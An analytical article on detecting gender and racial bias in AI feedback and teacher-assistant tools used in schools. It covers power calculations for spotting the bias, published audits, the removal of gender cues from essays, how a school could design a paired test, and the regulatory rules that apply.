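The students in Bangladesh who reported nothing unusual about a deliberately sexist assistant had each seen only one set of suggestions. A teacher who uses AI feedback sees many more, perhaps thirty sets for every assignment, and might hope to notice if the comments to girls sounded different from the comments to boys. The word counts from the American essay study show how much feedback a teacher would have to read to notice a difference.

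### How many essays a teacher would need

In Tan and colleagues' study, words from the female list made up about 6.65 per cent of the feedback when the prompt described the student as female, and 5.73 per cent when it described the student as male. These shares leave out very common words and topic words, so the gap of 0.93 points is one extra word from the list in every 108 of the remaining content words.

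Suppose a teacher collects the comments for girls and for boys and compares the two shares. The number of content words needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 is the usual significance cut-off, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for a real gap of this size to pass the cut-off 80 times in 100, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With the published shares,

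n = 7.84 × (0.0621 + 0.0540) / 0.00926² ≈ 10,600

At 150 content words per essay, that is about 70 essays by girls and 70 by boys.

This figure is too optimistic, because the formula treats every word as an independent draw, while words from the list tend to cluster in certain comments. The study's standard errors give an idea of how much this matters. Each description produced 2,400 sets of comments (600 essays and four models), and the standard error of the gender estimates was 0.089 points. If σ is the typical spread between sets of comments, then

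0.089 = σ × √(2 / 2,400), so σ ≈ 3.08 points

Independent words would give a spread of only about 1.95 points in sets of 150. With the larger figure, the number of essays needed in each group is

n = 2 × 7.84 × (3.08 / 0.926)² ≈ 174

A teacher with one class of 15 girls and 15 boys would get a significant result only about 13 times in 100, even though the gap is real. A secondary teacher with five classes of 30 would need the comments from two or three assignments. A determined teacher could collect those, but would also have to know which 20 words to count, and Tan and colleagues found those only by comparing thousands of sets of comments. The published gap is probably also too large, because they chose the words and measured the gap in the same feedback. If the true gap is half as big, the teacher would need four times as many essays, or about 700 in each group.

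Even then the result would be hard to interpret, since the girls and boys in a real class write different essays. The company that runs the tool can check for a difference much more easily. If it handles 10,000 essays a day, it collects 348 in about an hour, and it can resubmit any essay with a different description of the student.

### One response at a time

With a spread of 3.08 points, the gap corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.30. If a teacher compares the comments given to a randomly chosen girl and a randomly chosen boy, the girl's will have the larger share of list words only about 58 times in 100.

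A teacher could check for a difference by submitting the same essay twice, once with "she" in the request and once with "he". But the teacher has little reason to do this, because the first response already provides the feedback they needed. A single comparison can also mislead, because the output varies from run to run. The teacher may mistake random variation for bias, or see two sensible responses and wrongly conclude that the tool treats everyone alike.

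The difference is also hard to see because of what changes in the feedback. Warm praise looks like good teaching, and often it is. A teacher can notice a missing request for evidence only by rereading the essay and working out what the comments should have raised. An experienced teacher may well notice that the comments ignored a weak argument, but has no particular reason to connect this with the student being a girl.

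Some faults in classroom tools are obvious from a single output, while others appear only when many outputs are compared. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, asked the teaching platform MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug" and got religious images of Jesus, according to Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* But when Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programs, read plans for managing the behaviour of students with typically Black names, he first thought they were "pretty good". He noticed a difference only when he compared the whole sample with the plans for students with typically white names. Torney pointed out that teachers don't do this kind of analysis in their daily work.

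### When teachers pass the comments on

Du and colleagues consider the bias more dangerous because teachers tend to forward AI feedback to students with minimal changes. They cite *Empowering Instructors With AI* (Xavier and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates one feedback tool for instructors. Results from one purpose-built tool are weak evidence of how much teachers in general edit AI feedback, especially teachers who paste essays into a chatbot and have to copy the comments out.

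However, the workload makes light editing plausible. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) imagines an instructor who reads 50 economics essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each, a total of 85,000 words for one assignment. Copeland, who manages quality assurance at a business school in London, notes that makers of learning platforms already advertise built-in AI grading.

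His example also shows why careful checking is unattractive. To judge whether the AI comments fit the essays, the instructor still has to read the students' 75,000 words, plus 10,000 words of comments. The tool saves the time spent writing comments, but most of any further time saved comes from not checking them properly. Common Sense Media also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too readily.

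Tan recommends that teachers review the feedback before students get it, though The Hechinger Report points out that this sacrifices the instant response that makes these tools attractive. Review is still worthwhile because it would catch the comment about how community service can "benefit girls like us", as well as advice that is wrong. But teachers who review comments one by one are checking whether each is good enough to send. However carefully they read a single comment, they can't tell from it whether the student would have got the same one if she were a boy.

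Editing could hide the pattern further. If a teacher corrects only the worst comments, the obvious stereotypes disappear, but small differences in how often girls and boys get comments about evidence remain.

### Hidden prompts and student records

A teacher who types nothing about a student's gender may assume that the model receives no information about it. In a chatbot, the teacher largely controls what the model receives, but in a school platform, the software assembles the prompt and the teacher sees only the box for the essay.

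Tan and colleagues point out that feedback tools may connect to learning management systems, where schools keep assignments, grades and student details. Lena Phalen, one of the researchers, told Sparks that the tools are "essentially black boxes", and that it is unclear what information about students they receive this way. Only the company can say for certain whether a particular product puts a gender field into its prompt, and most companies do not publish their prompts.

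A field that seems harmless in a database may affect the feedback when it is included in a prompt. Sparks says that a language model does not set aside irrelevant details as a teacher can, because it treats everything in the prompt as part of the task. This is a little too strong as a general rule, since three of the six models that Du and colleagues tested showed no detectable response to the names "John" and "Emily". But a company can't know in advance whether its model will respond to such details.

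Customers may also want the personal details included. Tan and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that teachers would like AI systems to respond to students' identity and culture. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to share students' learning needs and challenges with the tool. It also advises schools to set rules on which student information may be entered. Both recommendations are reasonable, but the second may limit what teachers can share.

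### Audits of tools in use

Almost all the experiments so far sent prompts directly to a model. A classroom product adds its own instructions, filters and data. These could weaken or strengthen a bias, so the product itself needs testing.

The best-known test of this kind comes from Common Sense Media (2025), which assessed Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's teacher assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated such tools a "Moderate Risk" overall. Part of the assessment covered behaviour intervention plans, which set out how school staff should respond to a student who disrupts lessons. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the researchers used the behaviour plan tools in MagicSchool and Gemini to generate plans for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50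 times with typically white names and 50 times with typically Black names, half of them male and half female.

For Annie, Gemini emphasized "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression. For Kareem, it recommended that staff define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. Common Sense Media concluded that the tools recommended more punitive measures for students with Black names.

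The published examples don't amount to a gender result. Annie and Lakeesha both have female names, and Kareem differs from Lakeesha in gender, but two names can't show whether gender made the difference. The researchers could still compare all the male names with all the female ones. With 50 plans for each gender, the comparison would have 80 per cent power only for fairly large effects:

d = 2.8 × √(2 / 50) = 0.56

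The test would detect an effect of 0.30, the size of the gender gap in the essay study, only about one time in three. Behaviour plans might show larger effects, though. The tool had only a short description of the student, so the name was a large part of its input, whereas an essay gives a model much more to respond to.

Google turned off the shortcut for these plans in Google Classroom while it did more testing. Both Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the findings. This is hard to evaluate, because the pattern may never have been there, the companies may have run too few prompts, or the model may have changed in the meantime. Common Sense Media and the companies could settle much of the disagreement by publishing all the outputs with the date and model version, as Benedetto and colleagues did with their lists of degree courses.

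MagicSchool also told Chalkbeat that it displays warnings about bias and tells users not to enter students' names. If everyone followed that instruction, the situation in the name test would never arise, but a teacher in a hurry may well paste in an email or a report without removing the name.

In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, another audit of a classroom tool, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) compared one tutor running on several models. This design is useful because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the teacher sees. If results differ between models, an audit done before the change is weak evidence about the product afterwards.

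Companies sometimes run their own checks, but these can easily measure the wrong thing. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, the American tutoring provider UPchieve describes one such check. As an early step, it had models complete prompts about European Americans and African Americans, taken from a public collection of 23,679 prompts, and used a program to rate how positive the language was towards each group. This could reveal a model that writes hostile text about Black people, but not one that gives girls warmer comments and less advice about evidence, because those comments would all count as positive.

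### Would removing names and pronouns help?

If gender cues change the feedback, the obvious remedy is to remove them. This is easy for stated gender and names, because software can automatically leave out the gender field and replace the name with a placeholder. If the comments should greet the student by name, the software can put the name back after the model has written them.

Clues about the student are harder to remove from the essay itself. Tan and colleagues cite *Can language models guess your identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) as evidence that language models can infer who wrote an essay from the text. Besides gendered words, the clues could include the choice of topic, examples and style.

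Recommendation letters give an idea of how much gender information can remain after such cleaning. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists. They replaced the applicants' names with markers and changed every male word on a long list to its female counterpart, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother". Then they trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender from the remaining text.

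They also used two methods to look for words that still indicated gender. SHAP estimates how much each word pushes the model towards one answer, and TF-IDF finds words distinctive of the letters for one gender. For each method, they hid the ten most indicative nouns, verbs and adjectives for women and for men, then retrained the models. The table shows the results for two of the three models. The last column averages the percentage of women and the percentage of men whom the model identified correctly, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

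| Model and version of the letters | Accuracy | Average for women and men |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, original letters | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| DistilBERT, gendered words replaced | 63.3% | 57.3% |
| DistilBERT, SHAP words also hidden | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| DistilBERT, TF-IDF words also hidden | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 2, gendered words replaced | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama 2, SHAP words also hidden | 69.0% | 50.0% |
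| Llama 2, TF-IDF words also hidden | 68.5% | 49.7% |

Alexander and colleagues describe an accuracy of 63 per cent as well above chance, but a program that answered "man" every time would score 69 per cent, because 69 per cent of the letters were for men. The last column gives a fairer measure, the average of the accuracy on men's letters and the accuracy on women's. DistilBERT labelled 74 per cent of the men's letters as male, but it also labelled about 60 per cent of the women's letters as male. With roughly 900 letters in the test set, chance would typically move the average by about 1.7 points, so 57.3 per cent is a weak signal but clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

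Hiding the telling words made almost no difference to DistilBERT. Its average fell by about a point or less, which is within chance. For Llama 2, the paper reports a much larger drop of about 15 points in its main measure, but this result shows little about how much information the letters still contained. The retrained model had an accuracy of 69 per cent and an average of 50, which is what a program gets by answering "man" every time, so it seems to have stopped distinguishing between the letters.

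Some of the words associated with gender in the letters also appear in the essay feedback, but not always for the same gender. "Wonderful" was typical of letters for women, and Tan and colleagues found it more often in comments for female students. "Respectful" was typical of letters for men but of comments for girls. A list of gendered adjectives drawn from one kind of text would therefore work badly for another.

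Student essays may contain more or less information about gender than these letters do. A referee who knows the applicant may describe women and men differently, whereas a student writing about driverless cars is not describing a specific person. But students choose their own examples, and may choose people of their own gender. Either way, a model that can detect gender after training on 7,000 labelled examples does not necessarily use that information when asked for feedback.

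In the essay study, students' real characteristics affected the wording of the feedback far less than a description in the prompt did, which suggests that the model makes little use of what an essay reveals about its writer. Some of these small effects were statistically significant, and Tan and colleagues say this is consistent with models inferring who the writer is. It could also just mean that girls and boys write somewhat different essays and so get different comments. On this evidence, leaving the description out of the prompt removes most of the problem, and removing other clues to the student's identity would help much less.

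Further cleaning also has drawbacks. Alexander and colleagues warn that hiding words leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences, and suggest that their method suits machine readers better than human ones. It does not suit a model that gives writing feedback, because the model has to comment on the grammar. Changing every "he" to "she" avoids the gaps, but the same kind of swap shifted the comments of all six models in the word-swap experiment. Changing both to "they" requires new verb forms, and a program that gets one wrong will add an error for the model to correct. And if a girl argues from her experience as the only girl in a robotics club, a neutral version loses part of her argument.

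### How a school or vendor could test a tool

Together, the experiments described so far include most of what a good audit needs, but none includes all of it. An audit should start with essays from students' own assignments, because Tan and colleagues found that the words that indicated gender varied a good deal between two assignments. The school should remove the writers' names and get permission to use the essays. A public collection of essays would be enough for a first attempt.

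The tester then submits each essay through the product in two versions that differ only in the gender cue. On a platform connected to student records, the tester creates two invented students whose records match except for gender. This also tests whether the gender field reaches the model, without the company having to disclose its prompt. If the comments for the two students differ no more than repeated comments for one of them, the field either doesn't reach the model or has no detectable effect.

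Each version has to go in several times. Suppose a school uses 100 essays and submits both versions five times, for 1,000 requests in total. If all the spread in the essay study came from random variation between runs, the smallest gap the school could detect with 80 per cent power would be

2.8 × 3.08 × √(2 / 500) ≈ 0.55 points

That is well below the published 0.93. The calculation assumes that the cue has a similar effect on every essay. If it strongly affects some essays and not others, a sixth run of the same essay helps less than a new essay. Still, a company could automate 1,000 requests with far less effort than most of its advertised features require.

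The tester should mask names and gendered words in the comments before comparing them, or greetings and quotations will look like differences in advice. Du and colleagues have published their code, but it would need this step added. The tester should also choose the measures before seeing the results. Picking out words that differ and then reporting how much they differ would repeat the selection problem in the essay study.

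Embedding distance is a poor main measure because a school can't act on a cosine distance of 0.01. It is more useful to know whether girls get fewer comments about evidence. Teachers could count these comments without knowing which version they are reading, and judge whether each comment gives the student a clear next step. For a large audit, a model could do the marking once its labels agree well enough with the teachers', as Zhao and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators. This check should use comments that were not used to write the marking rules.

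An audit that varies only gender can miss a difference that affects, say, only girls with immigrant backgrounds. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) examines such combinations of characteristics in explanations for science and engineering students in India and the United States. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of versions to test, so a school with a limited budget might do better to test gender alone with enough essays than to test eight combinations with a dozen essays each.

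The result applies to one version of one product. The essay studies tested models from 2025 and earlier, and schools now have access to newer ones. Tan and colleagues argue that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and cite research in which models built to avoid bias still made biased associations between words. But that research measured word associations, not feedback, and GPT-5.2 was close to even-handed in the counselling test by Adamczyk and colleagues. Newer tools may be better or worse than the ones studied, so the test has to be repeated when the model changes.

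### What the rules require

Schools in the United States have had little official help with this problem. When Common Sense Media published its assessment in August 2025, Chalkbeat noted that the federal education department's recent AI guidelines did not directly address bias in these tools. Common Sense Media's advice to districts covers privacy, training, rules for reviewing AI material and rubrics for judging its quality. This advice is sensible, but a rubric applied to one comment at a time misses the difference for the same reason a teacher's review does.

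The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. A tool that grades essays fits this description well, but a tool that only drafts comments for a teacher is less certain to count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, provided they do not profile people. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education.

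The Act's rules on human oversight name automation bias, so a provider has to help users stay aware of it. That may make teachers read more carefully, but they still won't see the comment the tool would have given if the gendered wording had been different. The duty to examine data is closer to what is needed, but it does not specify a paired test of the feedback students receive, so a company could examine its data thoroughly without running one.

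Schools can ask for a paired test when they buy a tool, without waiting for legislation. A contract could require the company to list which student details enter the prompt, report results for the model in use and repeat the test when it switches models. Large suppliers sometimes accept such conditions. In 2026, Education Week reported that Anthropic would allow school districts more contract protections for privacy and safety, after a teachers' union demanded safeguards for teachers who use Claude.
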